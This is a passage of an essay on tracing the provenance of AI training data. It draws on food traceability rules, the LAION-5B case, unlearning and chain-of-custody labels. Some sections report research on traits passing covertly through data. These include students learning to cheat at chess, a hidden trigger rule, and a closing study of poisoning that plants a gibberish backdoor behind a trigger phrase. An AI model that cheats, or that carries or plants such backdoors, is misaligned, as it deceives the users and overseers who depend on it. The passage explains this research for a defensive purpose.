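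Even an investigator with the entire corpus can miss something important about it. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait of another from data that seems unrelated to that trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. It has five steps:

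1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as wolves.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format, and keep 10,000 lists.
4. They fine-tune a "student" on these lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never sees the instruction about wolves.
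5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

Before it was fine-tuned on the 10,000 lists, which contained only numbers, the model answered "wolf" 8.9% of the time. In the most successful run with the model's standard settings, the student did so 50.4% of the time.

The effect is easy to disrupt. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training, the figure fell to about 13%. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all, and another model, Llama 3.1, showed no effect with any animal they tried. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they concluded it was a fragile by-product of LoRA. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal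 Learning Through Pretraining*, later produced the effect without LoRA in a much smaller model, so LoRA can't be the whole explanation.

The transfer of a trait also depends on whether the teacher and the student began as the same model. In the original experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a model from a different family. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two must share their starting weights, because only then will the student link the odd patterns in the numbers to the same trait as the teacher does.

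Tang and colleagues tested this by training more than 5,000 students for each of the pairings in the table below. They counted a student as affected if it favoured the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. The comparison students had not learned from a biased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Affected students | Typical gain among affected students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
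| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

*The gain is the median rise, in percentage points, in the probability of naming the animal.*

The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is then usually weak. Most of these models were tiny by current standards, and the strongest transfers between different models often came after so much training that the student's general command of language had suffered. A company that distils a rival's unrelated model probably faces less risk than one that trains a new model on text from its own previous version.

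An unwanted preference for wolves would do little harm. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether more complex traits could pass from teacher to student in the same way, again with both built from the same model. They trained a teacher to count letters in phrases, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. A control student, fine-tuned on the original model's answers to the same questions, scored 26.6%. Changing which parts of the models they trained raised the student's score to 59.8%.

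In another experiment, the team steered a teacher to cheat at computer chess and had it write lists of numbers. Students trained on those lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The team also passed on a hidden rule to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name, but the student followed it only 23.5% of the time. In both experiments, the students learned from the probabilities the teacher gave its most likely next words. A developer training on ordinary text from another company's model would not normally have those probabilities.

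Better inspection may catch some of this. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a program that searches for a written instruction that would account for a dataset. The researchers tested it on pairs of better and worse answers selected to make models flatter their users or behave badly. SALVE recovered the hidden trait, and on randomly selected pairs it nearly always returned a bland instruction. It may not find every trait, though, and an auditor would need a reason to run it on a file of random numbers.

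A record of where the data came from would give her that reason. If the file's entry lists the exact model that wrote the numbers and the instructions it had, she knows which traits to look for, but an entry like "ChatGPT, version unspecified" leaves out both.

The entry should also say who selected the data. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) report early results from an experiment with no teacher model. They took truly random numbers, calculated which ones nudged a model away from preferring elephants, and set the training program to ignore those. The model's stated favourite animal shifted towards elephants. A record describing the data as "random numbers from a standard generator" would have been correct but would have omitted the selection that changed the model.

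## What would lot records for training data contain?

A record of only where a file came from omits what people did to it afterwards, such as selecting the random numbers that shifted a model towards elephants. Food law had a similar gap for years. The older rules require firms to record whom they dealt with, and a newer American rule would also require them to record what they did to the food.

### One step back, one step forward

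Since 2005 the European Union's General Food Law has required every food business to know which firms supplied it and which firms it supplied. People in the trade call this "one step back, one step forward". An investigator can go from each firm to the next, so nobody has to know the whole chain. The American rules behind the forty-grocery test worked in much the same way.

The European law doesn't require a business to link the goods it receives to the goods it sells. A bakery that buys flour from three mills and sells bread to forty shops can comply with two lists, one of mills and one of shops. If one mill's flour turns out to be contaminated, the bakery may not know which shops received bread made from it.

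A developer could keep the same two lists for data. One would name the vendors and websites that supplied the data, and the other would name the models the developer trained and the customers it sold data to. An author who found her book in a vendor's files could learn from these lists that the developer had bought from that vendor, but not which of the developer's ten models were trained on the book. Tracing the book to a model would require the developer to also record what happens to data inside the company.

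### The lot code

The US Food Traceability Rule, which the FDA published in November 2022, requires that kind of record for certain foods, including leafy greens, cucumbers and soft cheeses. The FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* explains that the rule lists "critical tracking events", such as harvesting, cooling, packing, shipping, receiving and transformation, and the "key data elements" that a firm must record for each event.

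For example, the firm that first packs lettuce after harvest gives it a traceability lot code, often a string of letters and digits. Firms that later ship or receive the lettuce must include that code in their records and may not replace it. But a processor that shreds lettuce from several lots transforms it, so the processor assigns a new code to the bags and records which lots went into them. An investigator can then trace a bag back to the fields.

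Firms must also have a written plan that explains how they assign codes, and growers must include a map with the coordinates of each field. If lettuce from an exempt supplier arrives without a code, the buyer usually has to assign one. When the FDA asks for records, a firm has 24 hours to produce them, unless the agency agrees to a longer period. In an outbreak, most firms would have to send a sortable spreadsheet.

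The rule covers an ingredient only while it stays in the form on the FDA's list, such as fresh. Fresh spinach in a salad is covered, but spinach in canned soup is not. This makes sense for food, since cooking kills most of the germs the rule is about. A data rule that copied this limit would stop at the training run, because a model's weights are no longer text. But an author who objects to the use of her book would still object after training, so a data rule would have to cover the trained model too.

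No firm has had to follow the American rule yet. It was due to apply from January 20, 2026, but the FDA proposed a 30-month delay, and Congress then told the agency not to enforce the rule before July 20, 2028. Congress also told the FDA to look for "additional flexibilities" in lot-level tracking. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that companies at a public meeting in June 2026 broadly supported the rule's aims but asked for leeway with mixed lots and broken cases.

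An FDA paper on easier ways to meet the lot-tracking requirement, *Identifying Additional Flexibilities*, explains the difficulty. Pallets often reach a distribution centre with several lots on them, and workers mix the lots further as they fill the shelves. Some centres say they would have to scan every case to know exactly which lots went to which shop. They would prefer to list a range of lot codes that might be in a shipment, or the most likely codes plus a few other possibilities.

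Marler (2026) reported in *The food Traceability Rule has been law since 2022* that the FDA had scheduled another meeting on lot-level tracing for November 6, 2026, with written comments due by December 6. The agency was also planning to exempt some restaurants and small firms, according to Beach (2026) in *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule*.

Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, argues in *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11* (2026) that the lot code is the only part of the rule that speeds up an investigation. His clients have an interest in strict rules, but the grocery test supports him, since firms' records lacked lot numbers more often than any other detail. Many firms in that test could offer only a range of possible deliveries, and distribution centres now want permission to do roughly the same. A range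 of two or three lots would still narrow a search considerably.

The distribution centres' objection is mostly about labour, which is much less of a problem for data. A worker has to scan each case of lettuce, while a program that copies a file can log the file's code with almost no extra work.

### The same events for data

The rule's structure applies fairly directly to training data. The table below lists what a developer would need to record at each of seven common events in the making of a corpus.

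| Event | Nearest event in the food rule | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Harvest and first packing | Web address, date, name of the crawler, code of the page as downloaded, any licence or opt-out notice on the site |
| Purchase | Receiving | Seller, date, contract and permitted uses, the seller's lot code, the seller's own list of sources |
| Filtering | Transformation | Lots in and out, program version, settings, documents removed |
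| Duplicate removal | Transformation | Lots in and out, the test for a duplicate, the copy kept, the addresses of the copies dropped |
| Synthesis | Transformation | Source documents, exact model version, instructions, how anyone selected the output |
| Mixing | Transformation | Every lot that went in, its share, how often the mixture repeats it |
| Training run | None | Code of the mixture, starting weights, program version and settings, code of the finished weights |

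As with lettuce, a purchase doesn't create a new code. The buyer keeps the seller's code, or assigns one if the seller has none. Filtering, duplicate removal, synthesis and mixing all produce a new lot linked to the old ones. Anyone who sells or publishes a dataset would also need to record who received it, the forward step that sites with anonymous downloads leave out.

### Two sources, one model

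A program can compute an identifying code for a data file, called a content hash, from the file itself. Huang and colleagues used short codes of this kind to match identical math problems. A hash made with SHA-256, a common method, is 32 bytes long whatever the file's size, and changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash. A tomato loses its lot number when a shop assistant takes it out of the case, but anyone who finds a stray file can recompute its hash and look it up.

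Suppose a developer wants to train a small model on gardening. The developer crawls three pages from a forum and buys two magazine articles from a vendor. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Lot | Where it came from | Documents in it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Crawl of the forum | 3f9a, 81c2, d07e |
| P1 | Purchase from the vendor | 81c2, 5b16 |
| C2 | C1 after a spam filter | 3f9a, 81c2 |
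| M1 | C2 and P1, mixed, with duplicates removed | 3f9a, 81c2, 5b16 |
| W1 | Model trained on M1 | None (the weights have their own hash) |

Document 81c2 appears in both sources because a forum member pasted one of the magazine's articles into a post. The program that removes duplicates keeps one copy, and the developer records that the text came from both sources.

A year later, the developer learns that the vendor had no right to sell the articles. It looks up P1 and finds that P1 went into M1, which went into the model W1. It can now tell the magazine which model used its articles. It also knows that deleting P1 is not enough, because rebuilding the mixture from C2 alone would bring 81c2 back in through the forum.

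The hashes no longer link copies once someone changes the text. If the forum member had corrected a typo, the two copies would have had unrelated hashes, and the developer would have needed a separate program to find near-copies. If a model had rewritten page 3f9a as a quiz question, the question's hash would not have pointed back to the page, and the developer would have known of the connection only from its record of the synthesis.

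### How much space would the records take?

A developer might need to keep records for 10 billion documents. If each record takes 200 bytes, the total is 2 trillion bytes, or 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Two hundred bytes is enough for the document's hash (32 bytes), the hash of the version it was made from (32), a web address of typical length (about 100), and the date, lot code and licence code (36 in total). If the documents average 5,000 bytes each, the corpus itself takes 50 terabytes, so the records add 4% to the storage needed.

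The developer might also want records of pages it threw away, in case someone later asks whether it ever held them. If it threw away nine pages for every one it kept, the records would grow to 20 terabytes. Storing that much is still cheap for a company that can afford to train a large model.

Finding the information for a lot record is the hard part. A crawler can record a page's address and download time, but it usually can't determine who wrote the page or whether the site had permission to publish it. For most web text, the record would therefore start with a website, much as the record for a bag of cocoa starts with a cooperative.

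A developer could keep these records private and still let others check one entry. It would arrange the 10 billion hashes in a Merkle tree, hashing them together in pairs, then pairing and hashing the results until a single hash remained. The developer would publish this final hash before any dispute arose. To prove later that a document was on the list, it would reveal one neighbouring hash at each level. Since 2³⁴ is about 17 billion, 34 levels are enough, and the whole proof takes about 1,100 bytes. The proof would show only that the document was on the developer's list. Auditors would still have to check that the developer trained the model on everything on the list and nothing else.

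### Formats that already exist

Nobody would have to invent a file format for this. Several organisations already maintain one:

| Format | Who maintains it | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Data Provenance Standards | OASIS, a standards body, building on work by a business group, the Data & Trust Alliance | Issuer, dates, method of collection, licence, location of consent documents, links to the records of source datasets |
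| Croissant | MLCommons, an AI engineering consortium | Files and their hashes, structure, licence; an extension covers collection and labelling |
| SPDX 3.0 | The Linux Foundation | Separate entries for datasets and models, with links such as "trained on" |
| CycloneDX | OWASP, a software security foundation | Datasets, their owners and custodians, ancestors, and the steps that produced something |

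"Data bill of materials" is a looser term for any itemised list of the data in a product, and it has no standard format.

Each of these formats covers part of the gardening example. The OASIS standard has the best fields for the purchase, since they cover licences and consent. Croissant is good for identifying files, although a single file on a hosting site may hold a million documents under one hash. SPDX could record that W1 was trained on M1, and CycloneDX could describe the filter and the mixing. A careful engineer could record nearly everything in the table of events by combining two of them.

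But the formats leave most of this optional. A publisher can produce a valid file that has a title, a licence and a download link but no information on where the data came from. The FDA's rule is stricter because it specifies which facts each firm must record at each event and which it must pass to the next firm. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* finds that AI has no comparable convention on what each party should vouch for, in how much detail, and who may see it.

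### Several parents and a random step

A record is more useful if someone other than its author can check it, and software engineers have tools for this. The 2019 paper "in-toto: Providing farm-to-table guarantees for bits and bytes" describes a system in which each person or program in a production process signs a statement with the hashes of its inputs and outputs. SLSA, a related framework, grades how far a user can rely on such statements. An outsider can sometimes also check a statement by repeating the process, which confirms it if the same source code and tools produce exactly the same program.

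*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* argues that these frameworks don't suit AI because they assume that each product has one parent and that the process always gives the same result. The first objection seems overstated, since an in-toto statement can list many input files, and the mixture M1 would fit easily. But having many ancestors does make tracing harder. A distilled model descends from both its teacher and the distillation dataset, and a merged model descends from every model it combines. OmniThought, the reasoning dataset, has nine levels of ancestry. If every dataset had three parents and none overlapped, the ninth level alone would have 3⁹, or 19,683, datasets. Real ancestors overlap a lot, but they also belong to different organisations, each of which would have to supply its own part of the record.

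The second point is more serious. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result. If a computer rounds to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. During training, thousands of processors finish their sums in a slightly different order each time, and the differences build up over millions of steps. Two runs with the same data and settings therefore end with different weights. If an auditor trained the gardening model again and got a different hash from W1's, she still wouldn't know whether the developer's record was true.

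The paper suggests separately checking every step that gives the same result each time. An auditor with access to C1 and P1 could run the filter and the duplicate remover and should get exactly M1. She would then have to rely on the developer only for the training run. Synthesis is also hard to check by rerunning it, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. For both steps, special hardware could in principle sign a statement about which program it ran on which data, but this doesn't yet work at the scale of the largest training runs.

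The paper also recommends recording decisions as well as files. A developer usually saves several versions of a model during training and releases the one that does best on its tests. If the developer changes the pass mark, it may release a different model even though the list of training files is the same.

### LAION-5B

The LAION-5B dataset shows what can happen without such records. Published by the German non-profit LAION, it lists more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included 1,008 confirmed instances of child sexual abuse material. Its researchers found them without viewing the images, by comparing the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images.

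The report recommended withdrawing affected models where feasible, but nobody could list them. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* attributes this to a lack of software connecting the dataset to the models made from it. Anyone could download LAION-5B without giving a name. People had also made smaller datasets from it, trained models on those, and adapted the models into thousands of others. Even in 2025, only about 7% of the models on Hugging Face declared a training dataset.

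If developers had published their models' lot codes, a search for LAION-5B would have found every model trained on it whose developer kept honest records. It would still have missed models whose developers kept no records or lied.

Records of individual images would have narrowed the search further. LAION-5B contained links, so each developer downloaded the images separately, at a different time and often after filtering. Some of the 1,008 images had probably gone offline by the time a given developer tried to download them. A developer with a hash of each downloaded file could have checked whether it ever held any of them, but ordinary hashes would not have matched if its software had resized the images. The fingerprints the Stanford researchers used can still match after resizing, so image records should include them too.

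LAION took the dataset offline and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. With the help of child protection organisations, it had removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report, leaving about 5.5 billion. LAION encouraged people with old copies to compare them with the new release and delete any links missing from it. This recall relied on people acting voluntarily, since LAION had no list of whom to contact, and it did not change models that had already been trained. Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face the same month, but other accounts continued to host copies.

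### A lettuce recall

Food investigators had much better records in the summer of 2026, when the parasite *Cyclospora* made thousands of Americans ill. By July 13, health departments had reported more than 400 cases linked to the outbreak, according to CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026). Many of the patients had eaten at Taco Bell. Michigan officials reviewed the meals of 190 of them and found that 90% had eaten iceberg lettuce.

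The FDA then traced the lettuce back from the restaurants. Not every Taco Bell in the affected states bought lettuce from the same supplier, so a supplier common to the restaurants where people fell ill was good evidence of the source. By July 16 the agency had found one, Taylor Farms de Mexico, which recalled its lettuce the next day, according to the FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026). The investigators had no confirmed positive test of the lettuce at that point, so the case for the recall rested on interviews and delivery records. A result announced on July 18 turned out to be false.

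The forward search also went reasonably well. The FDA confirmed that the recalled lettuce had gone to restaurants and other food-service customers in 31 states, and thought it might have reached eight other places, including Puerto Rico and Washington, D.C. The company's notice to these customers listed lot codes and use-by dates. Infections peaked before the recall at more than 1,000 in a single day, and averaged fewer than two a day in August. The FDA later checked that firms had carried out the recall and said it was confident that none of the lettuce was still on sale.

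The final count was 12,883 confirmed illnesses, at least 570 hospitalizations, and two deaths. Marler, whose firm represents many of the patients, says that tracing the lettuce took weeks, probably in large part because lot codes were missing. He may be right, but some of that time was unavoidable, because people take time to fall ill and get tested. The Safe Food Coalition cited the outbreak in asking Congress to end the delay of the traceability rule, according to Beach (2026), in *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule*.

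The recall was also broader than the evidence required. According to CIDRAP's *After withdrawing false-positive test, FDA says Taylor Farms lettuce still a focus* (2026), the company said that the FDA's tracing pointed to one farm with less than 1% of the US iceberg lettuce supply, but it withdrew all its iceberg lettuce from central Mexico. It may have done so out of caution rather than for lack of records. Gremillion (2026) complains in *Taylor Farms’ Recall Notice is Outrageous* that shoppers had trouble with the notice because it gave brands as abbreviations such as "PK" and "MARK".

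Investigators could use the same backward search for datasets. If several unrelated models produced the same false claim about a person, someone with the models' lot records could look for a dataset they had in common. The forward search would be harder to finish, because a dataset can sit on a hard drive for decades and anyone with a copy can make more, whereas the lettuce would have rotted within weeks even without a recall.

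### Removing data from a trained model

Once a developer has trained a model on a document, deleting the document doesn't change the model. Many training steps adjust the same weights, so no separate part of the model holds that document, and the developer can't remove it the way a shop can throw away the unsold half of a pallet of lettuce.

The surest remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without the document. This is extremely expensive for a large model, and by then other people may have adapted the old version or trained their own models on its output. Those models would also need retraining, and the developer would have to know about them.

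Researchers have looked for methods that need less computation, which they call machine unlearning. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their answers. If someone asks for a document to be removed, the developer retrains only the model that used it, which takes about a twentieth of the work of full retraining if there are 20 parts.

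The saving disappears quickly as requests come in. If the documents are spread at random, there is a 95% chance that a given part won't be affected by any one request. After 10 requests, about 40% of the parts need retraining (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and after 100 requests, more than 99% do. A developer with lot records could do better by keeping each supplier's lots together in one part. Then, if the vendor of the gardening articles lost its rights, only one of the 20 models would be affected. However, models trained on small parts of the data tend to be less capable than one model trained on all of it, and developers of large language models don't normally work this way.

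Other methods adjust the finished model. A developer might train it further to make the unwanted text less likely, while also training it on other material to preserve the rest of what it learned. This takes little compute, but it may only hide the information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested models that had been through several of these methods by storing their weights with fewer digits, a common way to make a model run on cheaper hardware. Before this rounding, models treated with the methods designed to preserve general ability retained on average 21% of the knowledge that was meant to be removed. Afterwards, the figure was 83%. The unlearning had apparently changed the weights so little that rounding undid most of it.

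Defining what a model should forget is also hard. The corpus may contain other newspapers' versions of a deleted article, and the model would have learned most of the same things from those. Membership tests are little help in checking whether the model has forgotten the article, because they also respond to near-copies.

Regulators have sometimes avoided these difficulties by ordering a company to delete the whole model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case with Everalbum, the company behind the photo storage app Ever. According to the FTC, Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos, and had kept photos that it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. It had also combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop its face recognition technology. The settlement required Everalbum to delete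 the improperly kept photos and any models or algorithms developed even partly with users' photos.

A company that deletes a model doesn't have to work out what the model learned from whose data, but it still has to know which models to delete. Everalbum had mixed its users' faces with other people's, so it needed a record of which models it had trained on each mixed dataset. Without such a record, a company would have to either delete models that may not have been trained on its users' faces or keep some that were.

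Copies outside the company are a further problem. The FTC's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in its shops, also required the company to tell third parties to delete the images and anything they had developed from them. A company can give that instruction only to recipients it has on record.

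## What can be claimed when sources are mixed?

Lot records show what went into a mixture, but the seller still has to decide what to put on the label. Commodity traders have rules for this, which ISO sorts into five chain of custody models. The model a seller follows determines what it may claim.

### One hundred tonnes of cocoa

Suppose a factory buys 30 tonnes of certified cocoa beans and 70 tonnes of uncertified ones, and grinds them into cocoa liquor, the paste used to make chocolate. The beans lose weight in processing, and the Rainforest Alliance uses a standard conversion rate of 0.82. The 100 tonnes of beans so give 82 tonnes of liquor, and the certified beans account for 24.6 tonnes of it.

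Under the *identity preserved* model, goods come from a single source and stay apart from everything else. If all 30 certified tonnes came from one cooperative, the factory could grind them in a separate run and put the cooperative's name on the resulting 24.6 tonnes of liquor.

The *segregated* model lets the factory combine certified beans from several cooperatives, as long as it keeps uncertified beans out. The label on the 24.6 tonnes could read "100% certified cocoa", but the factory could no longer say which cooperative a given tonne came from.

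In *controlled blending*, the factory mixes certified and uncertified beans in the same known proportion in every batch. It could label all 82 tonnes "30% certified cocoa", and the label would be true of each tonne.

Under *mass balance*, the factory can mix the beans in each batch however it likes, and it keeps an account of how much certified cocoa it has bought. It may then sell any 24.6 tonnes of liquor as certified, even if some of that liquor came entirely from uncertified beans. ISO calls this the credit method. The factory could instead use a rolling average and describe its liquor as 30% certified over a set period.

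*Book and claim* separates the claim from the cocoa altogether. The growers sell their 30 tonnes as ordinary beans and sell the certificates separately, perhaps to a chocolate maker on another continent. The chocolate maker can claim to have supported 30 tonnes of certified production, although it never received the beans. The factory that ground the beans can't make that claim.

ISO distinguishes what a buyer might expect of the goods they receive (an item-based expectation, such as that this bar contains certified cocoa) from what they might expect of the trade as a whole (a market-based expectation, such as that somebody grew as much certified cocoa as the label implies). Segregated goods meet both expectations. Mass balance and book and claim meet only the market-based one, so ISO requires sellers to make clear that the product may not physically contain what they claim.

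A firm may use a chain-of-custody model with a weaker physical link than its supplier's, but not a stronger one. A chocolate maker that buys mass balance liquor can't make a segregated product from it, however carefully it cleans its own machines.

ISO published separate parts on mass balance and on book and claim in January 2026. In the introduction to the mass balance part, ISO concedes that firms apply the model in different ways, which may confuse consumers and make the model less credible. Under book and claim, certificates change hands until an owner retires one to support a claim. ISO says a certificate can convey a unique right to make that claim, and the rules are meant to stop two companies from counting the same goods.

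The conversion rates also protect the growers' income. Pressing splits cocoa liquor into roughly equal weights of butter and powder. Under the rules of Fairtrade (2023), a certification scheme that sets minimum prices and premiums for farmers, one tonne of beans supports the sale of up to 0.41 tonnes of butter and 0.41 tonnes of powder. The factory's 30 tonnes therefore cover 12.3 tonnes of each. A maker of white chocolate, which contains butter but no powder, would have to buy 60 tonnes of Fairtrade beans to sell 24.6 tonnes of butter as Fairtrade. Fairtrade forbids the maker from swapping its unused powder allowance for butter because it would then need only 30 tonnes of beans, and farmers would earn the premium on half as many.

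### Who benefits from mass balance?

The main argument for mass balance is that it lets small producers sell certified crops to factories that can't afford to process them separately. A cooperative with 30 tonnes of beans is unlikely to persuade a large grinder to set aside a silo. Rainforest Alliance's *What is mass balance sourcing?* argues that money spent on separate tanks and silos would do more good on farms. It adds that farmers have no reason to care which bar their cocoa ends up in, provided they sold it as certified.

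Fairtrade likewise says that requiring full separation can limit farmers' sales of cocoa, tea, sugar and fruit juice. According to Fairtrade, its cocoa producers sold on average only about 34% of their harvest on Fairtrade terms as of 2021. They are short of buyers, so a rule that makes certified beans cheaper to handle could help them a good deal.

Critics object that shoppers think a certified chocolate bar contains certified beans. The British consumer group Which? warned readers about this in *Food assurance labels and what they mean* (2020), and Consumer NZ, its New Zealand counterpart, points out that a certified bar may contain no certified cocoa.

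Some chocolate makers also object to mass balance. Fair Trade USA, an American certifier, told TriplePundit (2015) that it lets companies make stronger claims as a product's fair trade content rises. Whinney, of the small chocolate company Theo, thought this didn't go far enough because mass balance still mixes the ingredients at the commodity level.

The problem seems to be more with the label than with the accounting. Fairtrade puts an arrow beside its mark on mass balance products to direct shoppers to an explanation on the back of the pack. A shopper who doesn't know what the arrow means may never turn the pack over. She still gets what she paid for if she wants to support farmers, but not if she wants to be sure that no child picked the cocoa she is eating.

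### Three hundred billion licensed tokens

A developer could face the same choice with a corpus of one trillion tokens, 300 billion of them licensed. "Trained on licensed data" would mean something different under each chain-of-custody model.

| Model | What the developer does | What the claim means |
|---|---|---|
| Identity preserved | Trains on text from one named supplier only | All the text came from that supplier, under its licence |
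| Segregated | Trains on the 300 billion licensed tokens and leaves out the rest | All the text was under licence, from one or more suppliers |
| Controlled blending | Trains on the whole trillion in a fixed mixture | 30% of the text was under licence |
| Mass balance | Divides the trillion among ten models of equal size, without tracking which gets the licensed text | Three of the ten models can carry the label, whatever they learned from |
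| Book and claim | Trains on any text and buys certificates for 300 billion tokens that others licensed | The developer supported licensing but may have used no licensed text |

Most customers would probably assume that the claim is the segregated one. A developer could avoid the misunderstanding by giving the percentage of licensed text, but even that can mislead, because developers often repeat text they consider good. If the developer trains the model on its licensed text three times and everything else once, 900 billion of the 1.6 trillion training tokens are licensed. The licensed share has risen from 30% to 56% without any new licences. An honest developer would state whether the percentage counts repeated text once or every time it is used.

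These rules come from commodity trade. ISO's chain-of-custody standard covers materials and products but not services as final outputs, so it probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that customers use over the internet.

The practical case for mass balance is also weaker for data. Cocoa companies mix beans largely because separate silos and production runs are expensive. A developer with good lot records can filter out unlicensed files at almost no cost. It would lose the other 700 billion tokens, and whether that is acceptable depends on how good a model it can train without them.

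### A segregated corpus

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of text, all of it meant to be in the public domain or under an open licence. An open licence lets anyone use, change and share a work for any purpose, so the team excluded text whose licence forbids commercial use or adaptation.

The corpus draws on 30 sources, including research papers, American patents, British parliamentary debates, court decisions, old books, computer code and Wikipedia. In ISO's terms it is segregated, because it combines many sources but is supposed to contain only text with the right kind of licence.

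Because many licence labels on public datasets are wrong, the team accepted a source only when it was confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. This ruled out some large collections, including OpenAlex (an index of research papers) and YouTube Commons (a set of video transcripts). The team also rejected text written by language models, because nobody has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce text that its owner is free to license.

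A licence on a whole collection isn't enough to claim that everything in it is licensed. FineWeb, a web dataset of 15 trillion tokens, has an open licence that covers only the compilation, and the pages in it still belong to whoever wrote them.

Web pages needed the most checking. The team searched 52 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for pages that mentioned one of three Creative Commons licences. Many were false positives, such as an ordinary article with one openly licensed photograph, so people checked the 1,000 websites that contributed the most text and kept only those that put all their content under a Creative Commons licence. For YouTube, the team hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that publish original material and transcribed over 1.1 million videos.

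The team then trained Comma, a language model with 7 billion parameters, or weights, on one trillion tokens from the corpus. The team also built a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so that no unlicensed text would be used at that stage. Comma beat older models of the same size and training budget, such as the first Llama, on more than half of the benchmarks. It did especially well on code and factual knowledge. It did worse on some tests of common sense, possibly because the Common Pile has little text from personal blogs or about hobbies and sport.

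Kandpal and colleagues also compared datasets by training identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed collections on every benchmark, but the model trained on FineWeb did best on most of them.

Leaving out unlicensed text therefore makes a model slightly worse at this scale. The results are weaker evidence about today's leading models, which are far more capable than any of these. The team had to repeat some sources about six times to reach a trillion tokens, and some up to 16 times for a version trained on two trillion. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most benchmarks. A developer that wanted to train on that much openly licensed text would have to find more of it than the team had.

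Even this corpus may contain text that it shouldn't. Kandpal and colleagues call it "license laundering" when someone redistributes a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant, for example by uploading a stranger's lecture to YouTube and ticking the Creative Commons box. Choosing channels by hand reduces the risk, but the team says nobody can find every case. A public-domain government report may also quote at length from a copyrighted book.

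One unlicensed document in a training set makes the claim "only licensed data" false, strictly speaking, just as one sack of uncertified beans means a silo no longer counts as segregated. "Licensed as far as we could establish" would be more accurate but less attractive on a label.

The claim is also narrower than it sounds. Most authors who chose an open licence years ago weren't thinking of language models, and the licence doesn't entitle them to payment. Many open licences require credit, which the team can give when it shares the text, but researchers are still working out how to trace a model's answer to the documents that influenced it.

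### Data doesn't run out

Mass balance works for cocoa because a factory uses up its beans. Under UNTP's *Chain of Custody and Mass Balance*, part of a draft United Nations protocol for supply-chain records, a site's closing stock must equal its opening stock plus what came in, minus what went out, adjusted for anything it made or consumed in production. The same arithmetic applies to an account of certified goods. FLOCERT's *Mass Balance* (2023), a training sheet from Fairtrade's auditor, sums up the order as "buy it before you sell it". If a factory has credit for 24.6 tonnes of certified cocoa liquor and sells 20, it has 4.6 left. When the account reaches zero, the factory must buy more certified beans before it can sell more certified liquor.

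A developer that trains a model on 300 billion licensed tokens still has those tokens afterward. In the mass balance row of the table, the developer divided its text among ten models, so only three could carry the label. But it could train all ten on the whole trillion tokens and cite the same 300 billion licensed tokens for each. Its account would never reach zero, so the rule against selling more than it bought would never prevent another claim.

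A tonne of cocoa beans gives 0.82 tonnes of cocoa liquor, but training data has no such conversion rate, because a model can write any amount of text. If a developer could call that text "licensed" because the model's training data was licensed, it could train a second model on the text, and a third on the second model's output, without paying for any new data.

Training a model doesn't use up the data, but a contract could limit how often a developer uses it. A publisher might license its archive for one training run, and a registry could cancel the licence after that run, much as the owner of a book and claim certificate retires it. This limit would depend entirely on the registry and on honest reporting, whereas a cocoa company can grind its beans only once, even if it lies about them.

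### How much can 250 documents do?

A quantity-based label also assumes that more text has more influence. On that assumption, if 99% of a corpus comes from reliable suppliers, the remaining 1% can't do much harm.

Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They planted documents designed to make their models produce gibberish when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt and write normally otherwise. Someone testing such a model without knowing the phrase would be unlikely to notice anything wrong.

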